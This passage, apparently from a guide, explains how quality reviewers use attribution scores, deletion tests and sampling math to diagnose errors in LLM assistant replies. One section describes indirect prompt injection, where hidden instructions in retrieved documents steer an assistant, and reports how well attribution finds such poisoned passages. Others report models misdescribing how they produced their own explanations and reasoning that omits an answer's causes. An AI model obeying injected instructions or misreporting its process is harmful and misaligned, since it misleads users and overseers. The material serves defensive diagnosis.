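With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five queries together have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, a 90% chance requires about 20,000 queries (Bilodeau et al.).

The reviewer usually has a much narrower question, such as whether the heading "Results for 2025" affected the reply. She can test this by changing the heading and rescoring the old reply, which takes one extra pass. If she wants to know what the model would write instead, she needs about 100 new answers. A heatmap can still save work by helping her choose which heading to change.

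### Overlapping features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, has a different theorem, about features that carry nearly the same information. It proves that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** the order matches the scores of the model being explained.
- **Stable:** the order is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
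- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

To prove this, suppose income and debt-to-income ratio overlap, and one training run produces a model that relies more on income while another produces a model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, and a complete ranking can't contain ties, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

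Among 50 models trained on a set of breast-cancer measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 changed order of importance in 48% of comparisons. But the order of correlated features can be stable if one matters much more than the other. In a set of real loans, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order was stable because age mattered about three times as much.

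The reviewer can still rank the sentences in a report, because the conflict arises only with at least two models and she is explaining one response from one fixed model. Her ranking can be faithful and complete, and the paper lists such single-model rankings as possible.

In the paper's simulated loan decisions, the main reason for rejection differed across 25 models for 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants. If a lender used one of those models to reject someone, that model's reason is still the relevant one for that decision. But the lender can't conclude that salary generally matters more than bonuses, because a retrained model might reverse the order.

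The theorem therefore affects the reviewer when the company updates the assistant, or when someone wants a conclusion about "models like this". She then has to run the attribution again on the new version. The paper's solution is to average the scores of 25 or more separately trained models and report ties, which is feasible for small models but not for a large assistant. The paper calls its DistilBERT test preliminary evidence for language models, because the test used attention weights, which lack the properties that the paper's numerical results assume.

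Overlap can also make attributions fail within a single model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution scores can fail on extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups. This supports the earlier advice to treat repeated figures as one source.

### What scores on the input leave out

Attribution scores divide up the influence of the text the analyst chose to score. Three other things can determine a response without receiving a score.

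#### Knowledge stored in the model

A model's weights store the facts it learns in training. Deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't change the weights, so those facts never appear in the difference between the results with and without that sentence.

Suppose the reply has a probability of 0.80 with the annual report and 0.60 without it. The report raises the reply's log probability by only ln(0.80 / 0.60), or 0.29. If the sentence on page 12 scores 0.20, a chart could correctly show it receiving 69% of the credit, even though the reply was already likely without the report. The reviewer should therefore give the reply's probability without the report next to any percentage.

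That 0.60 doesn't measure memory, though, because part of it may come from the wording of the question or from what the assistant had already written. Deletion also can't show whether the model read or recalled an answer when it could have done either. For a better test, she uses the method that Abbas and colleagues used for dates. She replaces 3.6 million with an invented figure everywhere in the report and checks whether new answers give the invented figure or the old one.

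#### The calculation in between

Attribution scores connect the input to the output without showing the steps between them. Suppose a report says that profit rose by 0.5 million to 4.1 million, and the model correctly gives the previous year's profit as 3.6 million. High scores for both numbers would be consistent with the model having subtracted one from the other, or having used the two together to recall a passage from its training data.

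The reviewer can tell these apart by changing the numbers to 0.7 and 4.4 and checking whether the answer becomes 3.7. If this works for many pairs of numbers, she has good evidence that the assistant can subtract, but not of how it does so. To learn how, researchers have to look inside the model, for example with causal tracing, which alters internal values to find out which ones the answer depends on. If the subtraction goes wrong, the attribution scores may point to two correct numbers and leave the error unexplained.

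#### Chance

Suppose the software draws the next token at random, with a probability of 0.75 for "4" and 0.20 for "3", and it draws "3". Attribution can explain why "3" had a probability of 0.20 rather than 0.05, but nothing in the input explains why the software drew it this time.

The reviewer should therefore record the probability of the target token before looking for a cause. She can also generate the answer again 100 times. If about 20 answers are wrong, she can say that this input produces the error about one time in five. A change to the heading that reduces this to 5 in 100 is a real improvement, even though the original input usually produced the right answer too.

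### Asking the model for its reasons

The reviewer could also ask the assistant why it wrote 3.6 million. It will probably give a clear answer, perhaps one that mentions the heading. But the model writes that answer after the mistake, and may do so by working out what a sensible explanation would be.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with how the models behaved. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as the same camera in two shops' catalogues. The researchers gave Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B pairs of records from ten datasets. Each model had to answer yes or no, score the parts of the records by importance, and propose a change that would reverse its answer.

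The scores depended on whether the prompt was a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or a request with ten worked examples. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's, measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. Agreement between prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

The models' scores for words were also inconsistent with their scores for whole fields. When Teofili and colleagues ranked the fields by the average of a model's word scores in each, the ranking often had almost no relation to the one based on the model's scores for whole fields.

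A deletion test measured faithfulness by removing from 10% to 90% of each record pair. The score was the area under the model's accuracy curve, with lower scores indicating more faithful explanations. The models' own explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, depending on the model, prompt and level of detail. LEMON and CERTA, two methods that alter the records and observe the results, scored below 0.1.

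The test favours LEMON and CERTA somewhat, because they choose important features by altering the records and the test also alters the records. The models' proposed changes are a more direct check, since each one is a prediction about the model's own behaviour. When the models proposed changes to whole fields, the answer reversed in 63% to 81% of cases, so at least about one in five of those predictions was wrong.

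Claude's explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, by 0.47 on the area measure with the plain prompt and 0.48 with the step-by-step prompt. With worked examples the gap shrank to 0.09, and for the other two models it was near zero with every prompt. The gap matters because reviewers mostly need explanations of wrong answers.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated the scores, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5's replies most often claimed that it had run LIME and gave the formulas, but several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama's replies named different methods from one record to the next. Claude's consistently described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run LIME. None of the three models had used a formal attribution method.

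The study covers yes-or-no decisions about structured records, so its numbers may not apply to open questions about long documents. But its conclusion fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the sentences that models list as evidence often fail to reproduce the answer.

A model's own account can still suggest which features to test. Teofili and colleagues' ELLMER method collects the features that a model names under all three prompts, keeps the most frequent ones, and tests only those by altering the records. Its explanations were nearly as faithful as those from testing every feature, and it used far fewer tokens. The reviewer can similarly ask the assistant which passages mattered and delete those first. If no deletion has much effect, she has to search the rest of the report.

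#### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to affect the answer, because the model reads it while writing the answer. Teofili and colleagues' step-by-step prompt is a limited test of whether such reasoning makes explanations more faithful. The prompt improved ChatGPT-5's and Llama's explanations when the models scored whole fields, but the improvement largely disappeared when they scored single words. Claude's explanations barely changed. In the closest comparison, ChatGPT-5's word scores with step-by-step reasoning were still 0.048 worse than LEMON's. Teofili and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that step-by-step reasoning does not always reflect what drove the answer.

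To find out whether the assistant uses its written reasoning, the reviewer can change "3.6 million" to "3.8 million" in the reasoning and let the assistant continue from there. If it then answers 3.8 million, the reasoning affected the answer.

To check whether the reasoning leaves something out, she changes the input and regenerates both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong figure in 80 of 100 runs with the heading and 15 of 100 without it, but mentions the heading in only 3 of the 80 wrong runs. Then the heading clearly influenced the answers, but the reasoning usually omitted it. The assistant can pass the first check and fail this one, so reasoning that affects the answer may still leave out some of the answer's causes.

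### Wording the conclusions

A reviewer's report on a response should state what she changed, what she measured and how large the effect was. Words such as "thought", "misread" and "because" usually imply reasoning that she hasn't tested. The sentences on the left below are for a reviewer who has run the tests they describe.

| A report may say | On that evidence alone, it may not say | What is missing |
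|---|---|---|
| "Deleting the sentence on page 12 lowered the reply's probability from 0.80 to 0.20." | "The assistant copied the figure from page 12." | A test with a different figure in that sentence |
| "Without the heading, '4' became more likely than '3'." | "The assistant thought the user was asking about 2024." | Tests that rule out other explanations |
| "Deleting any single row of the table on page 52 changed the log-probability by less than 0.05." | "The assistant did not use the table." | Deletion of the whole table and of any text that repeats it |
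| "The reply had a probability of 0.60 without the report." | "The assistant knew the figure from training." | A test with the figure replaced throughout the report |
| "With the heading changed to 2025, 93 of 100 new answers gave 4.1 million." | "Correcting headings will prevent this error." | Tests on other reports and questions |
| "When asked, the assistant named page 12 as its source." | "The assistant confirmed that it used page 12." | A deletion or replacement test |

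If the reviewer had run the heading tests, the manager's entry could read: "The assistant gave the 2024 figure for 2025. In this report, changing the heading from 'Results for 2024' to 'Results for 2025' corrected 93 of 100 new answers. We have not tested other reports, and we do not know how the heading led to the error."

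## Using attributions in routine quality checks

The corrected log entry took several tests, and a quality team can't design new tests for every doubtful response. It is easier if reviewers follow the same six steps each time, using a method that has already passed the team's acceptance tests:

1. Save the exact text the model received, the reply as sent, the model version and the generation settings.
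2. Mark the doubtful span, check it against the documents, and find the first token where the reply goes wrong.
3. Run the attribution method on that token.
4. Delete the top sources, singly and together, and rescore the old reply. Delete a few low-scored sources of similar length for comparison.
5. Classify the cause.
6. Fix it, generate new answers, and try the fix on other inputs.

In the first step, the reviewer needs the final prompt, not just the list of documents the search returned. In the conference talk *Observability for LLMs*, Munaf (2026), a reliability engineer at TikTok, describes an incident in which servers ran short of memory. Fewer documents fitted into each prompt, more replies stopped early, and complaints rose while the error rate looked normal. Attribution can't score a document that never reached the model, so a reviewer who relied on the search results would look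 for the fault in the wrong place.

### Causes and remedies

Before looking for a cause, the reviewer can sort the reply's sentences by where their content seems to come from. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for judging citations, uses four groups: sentences that restate the question, those that the retrieved text at least partly supports, those that follow from earlier parts of the reply, and those that rest only on the model's own knowledge. The reviewer sorts by reading, which can show what supports a sentence but not what caused it. The scores and deletions then help separate five common causes.

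| Cause | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Source misread | The right passage scores high for the wrong answer, and the answer changes when its figures change | Put the year or unit beside the figure; repair the table layout |
| Instruction underweighted | The instruction barely counts against the wrong token, and deleting it changes little | Reword it or move it nearer the question; enforce simple rules in software |
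| Irrelevant text overweighted | Text with no bearing on the question scores high, and deleting it makes the right answer more likely | Remove or correct the text; tighten the search |
| Instruction hidden in retrieved text | A sentence in a document that gives the model orders scores high, and deleting it restores a normal answer | Block the document, tell the security team and look for copies |
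| No context influence | Deleting all the retrieved text changes little, and the answer stays the same when the figures in it change | Check that the search found the right page; tell the model to admit when the documents lack an answer |

The last cause is the easiest to misdiagnose. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) compares words such as "the" and "which", which mostly depend on earlier words in the same sentence, with words that carry information, which also depend on distant parts of the context. In the paper's example, the invented words depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence. This pattern is a useful warning sign, but a correct statement can show it too if it follows from an earlier sentence of the reply, as in an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues: "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years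 old." In such cases, the reviewer should also trace the earlier sentence.

A developer should also read the text around a high-scored source. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that shows attribution scores as a heatmap and lets developers edit the prompt and try again. In one case, an assistant recommended a quiche to someone who couldn't eat eggs. The heatmap highlighted a line in one of the prompt's worked examples, which correctly noted that a soup contained onions the customer disliked. The mistake was in the next line, which told the customer to try the soup anyway, so a developer who read only the highlighted line would have missed it.

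### A worked case

This example and its numbers are invented. The reviewer's company also has an assistant that answers staff questions about travel expenses. Its system prompt includes "If the answer depends on the country, ask which country the employee works in." An employee in Spain asks about the daily meal allowance and gets the reply "The meal allowance is 45 euros a day", which is the German rate.

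The reviewer first chooses "The", the first token of the reply, as the target, because that is where the model started to answer instead of asking about the country. "45" is too late, since the model was already answering by then. She uses "Which" as the foil and checks that, when she puts it in place of "The", the model goes on to write "Which country do you work in?"

She runs AttnLRP on the logit of "The" minus the logit of "Which". She then deletes three sources in turn, the two with the highest positive scores and the instruction.

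| Source deleted | AttnLRP score | Probability of "The" | Probability of "Which" | Contrastive score from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72 | 0.18 | – |
| Old page of common questions | 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.08 |
| German travel policy | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Instruction to ask about the country | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

With the full prompt, "The" is four times as probable as "Which". Without the old page, "The" is half as probable as "Which". That page has the entry "What is the meal allowance? 45 euros a day", written when the company had only a German office. AttnLRP ranked the German travel policy second, but deleting it leaves the ratio at four, so it had no effect on whether the assistant asked about the country. Deleting the instruction doubles the ratio to eight, so the instruction did favor "Which", but too little to make it the more probable word.

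She classifies the fault as overweighted irrelevant text, with an underweighted instruction as a second cause. She then generates 100 answers for each version of the prompt. 73 of the original prompt's answers don't ask about the country. Removing the old page reduces this to 31, and also moving the instruction to the end of the prompt, just before the question, reduces it to 6.

Finally, she tries the new version on other questions. It asks about the country for 38 of the 40 questions where the country matters, but also for 3 of the 40 where it doesn't. The company can probably accept a few needless questions, but she would have missed them if she had tested only the original complaint.

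### How many faults this can explain

The travel case had a clear first wrong token and an obvious alternative, but many faults have neither. Tan and colleagues, whose rule for choosing a foil the reviewer followed, published a study in April 2026 that measured how often such a contrast exists when small Qwen3 models fail on four public benchmarks. They used a 4-billion-parameter model for the agent tasks and a 0.6-billion-parameter model for the others.

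A case counted as clean if it had an identifiable first wrong token, a foil token that led to a correct result, and a logit gap above 1 between them, making the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input in tokens | Clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks with tools | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
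| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

The usual obstacle was finding a suitable foil. Tan and colleagues couldn't find one for about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, and for over a third on the other two benchmarks. On EvalPlus, they couldn't identify the first wrong token in another 43% of cases.

For most of the clean cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the AttnLRP scores on the input were enough to suggest a cause. The most common cause on every benchmark was that the model gave too little weight to relevant text. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against this mistake, though it clearly did in a larger Qwen3 model.

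Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained, even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the model's layers. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20. It correctly wrote "1.4" but then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The input contained everything the model needed, so the fault was probably in the calculation, which input scores don't show.

Deciding whether a heatmap explains a failure also takes judgement. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed on whether the scores explained a failure in 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on the type of cause in 39% to 58%. After the discussion, their agreement on EvalPlus was 88% on the first question and 83% on the second. A quality team should therefore write down its definitions, with examples, and have a second person classify some of the cases independently.

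Tan and colleagues also masked the highest-scored tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, which worked every time, and 3.7 with plain gradients, which failed in two cases. They call this a fix, but the model may replace one wrong token with another, and they don't report whether the new answers were correct or compare the method with masking random tokens. The test shows that masking a few tokens can change the model's first choice, which makes those tokens a good place to start editing a prompt.

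If the reviewer's faults were like these, 1,000 of them would yield between 170 and 407 clean contrasts, and fewer explanations. The clean cases are also not typical, because in each of them changing a single token corrected the response. If 60% of the explained faults come from underweighted instructions, she can't assume that 60% of all faults do. Her monthly report should give the number of faults with no clean contrast beside the number for each cause.

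She could cover more faults by accepting foils that don't lead to a fully correct answer. When Tan and colleagues tried three other foils on each of 12 failures, an average of about 7.5 of the ten highest-scored tokens stayed the same. For faults with no usable foil, she can score the wrong span without a contrast, or change the input and generate new answers.

The evidence on causes comes from few cases. The percentages in the table imply about 145 clean cases across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but the paper's appendix lists only 57. The models were also far smaller than most commercial assistants, and larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the IFEval failures.

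### Checking statements, pruning the context and finding poisoned passages

Software can also use attribution scores without a person reading them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested three such uses of ContextCite.

Attributions can help check statements, because a statement is more likely to be wrong if the sentences that led to it don't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from each of the HotpotQA and Natural Questions datasets, and used 256 ablations to find the most influential sentences behind each answer. They then showed the model only those sentences, asked whether the sentences justified the answer, and took the probability of "yes" as a score. They judged these scores by AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. The AUC was substantially higher than when the model checked its answers against the whole context.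 The paper shows the gains in charts but doesn't list the values.

The second use is pruning, or generating the answer again from only the most influential sentences. On the same datasets, this improved answers when the software kept 2 to 16 sentences for HotpotQA and 8 to 128 for Natural Questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning can help because the model sometimes uses the right sentence but interprets it incorrectly when irrelevant text is present. If the model relied on the wrong sentence, pruning leaves it with the same bad evidence. Pruning also requires 256 extra passes per answer before the second attempt, so it makes more sense for answers that have failed a check than for all of them.

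The third use is finding poisoned passages. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, hoping that an assistant will retrieve it and obey. If the attack works, the hidden instruction has influenced the reply and should receive a high attribution score.

| Model and attack | Successful attacks tested | Poison ranked first | Poison in the top three |
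|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, instructions written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, text optimised by computer | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, text optimised by computer | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

The main text of the paper claims more than 95% for both handwritten and optimised attacks, but only the Llama result supports that.

Some of the misses came from attacks with a small effect. In one, a hidden sentence told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player, and the reply stayed mostly the same apart from that false detail. In such cases the reviewer should attribute the false detail on its own, because the rest of the reply draws on the genuine text. In another miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite pointed to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the attacker's text. ContextCite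 may have been right about the cause, because the model refused even without the attack.

These tests included only attacks that had worked, so they don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. Every reply has a highest-scored source, and in ordinary traffic it is nearly always harmless. A team that inspected the top source of 10,000 replies a day would spend most of its time reading harmless passages. It makes more sense to use attribution after something else has raised suspicion, such as an unexpected refusal or a link that the user didn't ask for.

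### Tracking credit by prompt segment

A team that runs attribution on a sample of responses every week can also follow how much credit goes to each segment of the prompt: the system prompt, the retrieved text, the conversation so far and the user's question. The usual measure is

share of a segment = sum of |score| in that segment / sum of |score| in all eligible segments

The vertical bars denote absolute values, so a negative score counts the same as a positive score of the same size. Suppose the system prompt's share falls from 29% to 18% between January and March. The team should rule out three ordinary explanations before concluding that the assistant has started to ignore its instructions.

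A change in prompt length can change a segment's share of the attribution. Suppose that in January the absolute scores add up to 10 for the system prompt, 20 for the retrieved text and 5 for the question. If the search then returns twice as many passages and the total for the retrieved text rises to 40, the system prompt's share falls from 29% (10/35) to 18% (10/55), even though its own total is still 10. The team should therefore record each segment's total score and number of tokens as well as its share.

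The average can also shift because the mix of requests changes. If the system prompt gets 30% of the credit for questions about company policy and 10% for requests to summarise a document, the average for an even mix is 20%. If summaries grow to 80% of requests, the average falls to 14%, although nothing has changed within either group. Comparing each type of request separately removes this effect.

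A new model version may produce scores with a different scale or spread. To measure this, the team can keep a fixed set of prompts and responses and score it with both versions. Tan and colleagues similarly compared saved versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think from different stages of its training. They used the same failures and token pairs throughout, so any change had to come from the model. As training progressed, the pull towards the wrong tokens weakened, and the user's request and the model's own earlier words contributed less to it.

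The Qwen3 experiments kept the sign of each score, which shares hide. In the smallest model, the instructions as a group did not count against the wrong tokens, but in the larger models they clearly did. On a chart of shares, an instruction that began to prevent errors would look the same as one that began to cause them. A change in shares is a reason to read some responses, but the team should not treat it as a fault until it finds a matching change in the error rate.

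### Storing private text

Attribution depends on the exact text, which may include names, medical details or confidential contracts. Munaf recommends recording the token counts, model, prompt version, document identifiers and reason the reply ended for every request. He advises care with raw prompts and replies, and recommends sampling and redacting them when engineers need to look more closely.

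The reviewer can keep the basic record for all requests and the full text only for those she examines. Someone may edit a document after a passage is retrieved from it, so the document's identifier is enough to recover that passage only if the company also keeps old versions.

Redacting a name such as "Maria Keller" with a black bar or a code changes the tokens and may change the attribution scores. It is safer to run the attribution first, on a system with restricted access, and redact afterwards. A reviewer who has to redact first can replace each name with another ordinary name, use it consistently, and rescore the reply. If the reply itself contains the name, the reviewer has to replace it there too, so the old and new log-probabilities are for different texts.

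A heatmap contains the whole prompt, and 32 ablations create 32 partial copies of it. The team should save the list of deletions and the resulting scores instead of the altered texts, and set a date for deleting the originals that complies with the law and its promises to users. Nobody can repeat the analysis after that date, so the team should record the results of the deletion tests in the log entry beforehand.

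### Whether attributions help reviewers find faults

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that high-scoring sources can serve as citations, so showing scores to reviewers would save them from reading a long document to check one statement. However, there seems to be no published trial of whether input attributions help people find faults in a language model's text. The available evidence comes from studies of other kinds of help and studies of images.

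The closest trial, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

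| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the share of errors people caught varied widely. If exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, these figures imply that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the passages and only 40% with the AI explanation. The passages are the closest to attributions, because they show text from the source without recommending a verdict. For answers that combined several facts, people were most accurate with the full article, though its lead over the passages was not significant. The participants were members of the public, and professional reviewers might be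 harder to persuade.

Two studies found that showing support for a model's answers can make people trust them more. *HoT* (2025) found that when a model highlighted the facts it had used, students checked its answers in nearly 25% less time but became more likely to accept them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources made them rely less on incorrect ones.

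Highlights may also help without people noticing. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to correct machine translations, and highlighted suspected errors for some of the translators. Those who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the serious errors the researchers had planted than those who saw none. But the highlights didn't consistently make them faster, and most thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors. Highlighting likely mistakes in the output is also more direct help than showing which input influenced it.

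The results for images are mixed. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study in which heatmaps helped circuit-board inspectors find 93% of defects, up from 82%, without slowing them down. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a trial with 35 neurosurgeons. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The review counts the heatmap as adding no accuracy. When the explanation led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

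Given these results, reviewers should decide whether a reply is right before they see the attribution scores, and use the scores only to look for the cause of any fault. A team can also run its own small trial by planting known faults in some replies and giving the whole set to two reviewers, each of whom sees scores for a different half. The team would compare the faults found, the false alarms and the minutes spent with and without scores.

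There is also little public evidence that organisations use token-level attribution as a routine check on live responses. Tenney and colleagues released a working tool, but their examples demonstrate prompt debugging. Munaf suggests a monitoring system with traces, simple quality tests and user feedback, but no attribution. In October, the Risk.net podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presented two Barclays quantitative analysts' method for monitoring AI, but the method uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Some companies may well run attribution routinely without publishing anything about it, but a team that starts now has no documented programme to copy.

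## How many responses to sample

A team has no documented programme to copy, so it has to work out how many responses to examine. A fixed percentage of traffic is a poor rule. Suppose 1% of an assistant's responses have a certain fault, and the team examines 1% of all responses. If the assistant writes 1,000 responses a month, the team examines 10, and there is a 90% chance that none has the fault. If the assistant writes a million, the team examines 10,000, far more than it needs to find one with the fault.

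The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of replies in it. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula that includes the size of the whole population. With N for the total number of replies, p for the expected fault rate and d for the acceptable margin of error, the sample size at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × N × p(1 − p) / [(N − 1) × d² + 1.96² × p(1 − p)]

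To estimate a fault rate of about 10% to within 2 percentage points, the reviewer needs 464 replies out of 1,000, 796 out of 10,000, or 864 out of a million. The total number of replies has little effect on the sample size unless the sample is a large part of that total.

These sizes, and those below, assume that every reply has the same chance of selection.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

Sample sizes like these apply to things the reviewer can count, such as faulty responses, but attribution gives her scores that don't establish whether a response is faulty. A correct response could have the same score of 1.39 for the sentence on page 12.

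Vets face a similar problem when they want to show that a herd is free from an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches...*, list four things to settle beforehand: what counts as a case, which population, which period, and the lowest rate the survey should detect. The reviewer might write, "A fault is a reply that gives a figure for the wrong year. We are checking replies from March about annual reports, and we want to find this fault if it affects at least 1% of them."

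The reviewer can apply that definition of a fault without attribution. Other definitions need it, such as "the reply cites the report, but deleting the whole report lowers the reply's log-probability by less than 0.1". The threshold is part of such a definition. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when tests try to provoke harmful replies, a stricter scoring rule counts more replies as harmful, so the measured rate rises even though the model is the same. Similarly, if the reviewer raised her threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 between March and April, she would count more faults in April even if the model had not changed.

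### Enough replies to see one fault

If a share p of replies has the fault, one random reply is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n independent replies are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance c of seeing at least one fault, the reviewer sets this equal to 1 − c and solves for n:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% fault and 95% confidence, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so she needs 299 replies.

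| Fault rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same calculation to plan audits of whether researchers understand the work that AI does for them. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

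The reviewer may need to see a fault more than once before she can explain it. In tests by Tan and colleagues, only about a fifth of failures to follow instructions had a clean contrast between a wrong token and a right one. If the same is true of a fault that appears in 1% of replies, only 0.2% of replies have a fault she can explain with such a contrast, and she needs 1,497 replies for a 95% chance of finding one. She also needs more replies to watch for several faults than for one. If five unrelated faults each appear in 1% of replies, she needs 457 replies for a 95% chance of seeing all five at least once.

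#### When the sample has no faults

A sample without faults limits how common the fault can be, but doesn't show that it never happens. If n replies contain no fault, the upper 95% limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it follows from the formula because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. With no faults in 300 replies, the limit is about 1%. A single fault in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

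*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many documents in a collection match a description by sampling them. If no sampled document matches, the system can report "fewer than" an upper limit instead of zero. It uses 90% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 2.3.

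How much the reviewer can conclude from a sample without faults depends on the fault rate she is worried about. Suppose she began by thinking that rates of 1% and 0.5% were equally likely. By Kaur's calculation, 458 replies without a fault would make 0.5% ten times as likely as 1%. But 520 replies without a fault are only weak evidence against a fault that occurs in 0.1% of replies, because 59% of samples that size would not contain it.

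### When the check makes mistakes

So far, the reviewer has recognised every fault in the sample. If her check catches only a share Se of faults, known as its sensitivity, the chance of detecting at least one is

1 − (1 − p × Se)ⁿ

If a check catches 60% of faults, it will detect a fault that occurs in 1% of replies in only 0.6% of them, so the required sample rises from 299 replies to 498. If the check finds no faults in 300 replies, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1.7% instead of 1%.

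If a check has zero sensitivity to a fault, no sample is large enough to reveal it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automatic check on an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests, but people who read them found 23 separate defects. A language model that graded the conversations had often recorded such problems in its notes, but the check did not use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Before a team applies the rule of three to an automatic check, it should plant known faults and measure how many the check catches.

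#### False alarms

Suppose the check also flags 4% of sound replies. Among 10,000 replies with a 1% fault rate, it flags 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 396 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 13% of its flags are correct. Even if the assistant made no errors, a sample of 299 replies would produce about 12 flags.

The simplest remedy is to have a person read every flagged reply, about 23 in a sample of 498. Vets similarly retest animals that test positive. Meletis and colleagues warn that analysts shouldn't assume there are no false alarms if the infection is common or nobody retests.

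A team that can't read every flagged response can decide in advance how many flags to tolerate, but then it needs a much larger sample. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives figures for a tapeworm test that catches 94% of infections and gives false alarms for 4% of healthy samples. To be 99% confident that the infection rate is below 1%, health officials can allow at most one positive in 100 samples, and a region with no infections would pass only 8.7% of the time. With 7,500 samples, they can allow up to 325, and the same region would pass 93.2% of the time.

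The team can also correct the flagged share for the check's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from 1978 for language models that grade answers:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of sound replies that the check passes, here 96%. The check flags 4.56% of replies, so the formula gives 0.0056 / 0.56, or 1%, which is correct. But if the reviewer had estimated the specificity at 97%, she would get 2.7%, and at 95%, −0.8%, which is impossible. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, she would have to check about 1,476 sound replies by hand. Reading 299 replies herself is less work when the fault is rare.

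The formula is even less reliable when the check barely separates faulty replies from sound ones, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply in this case.

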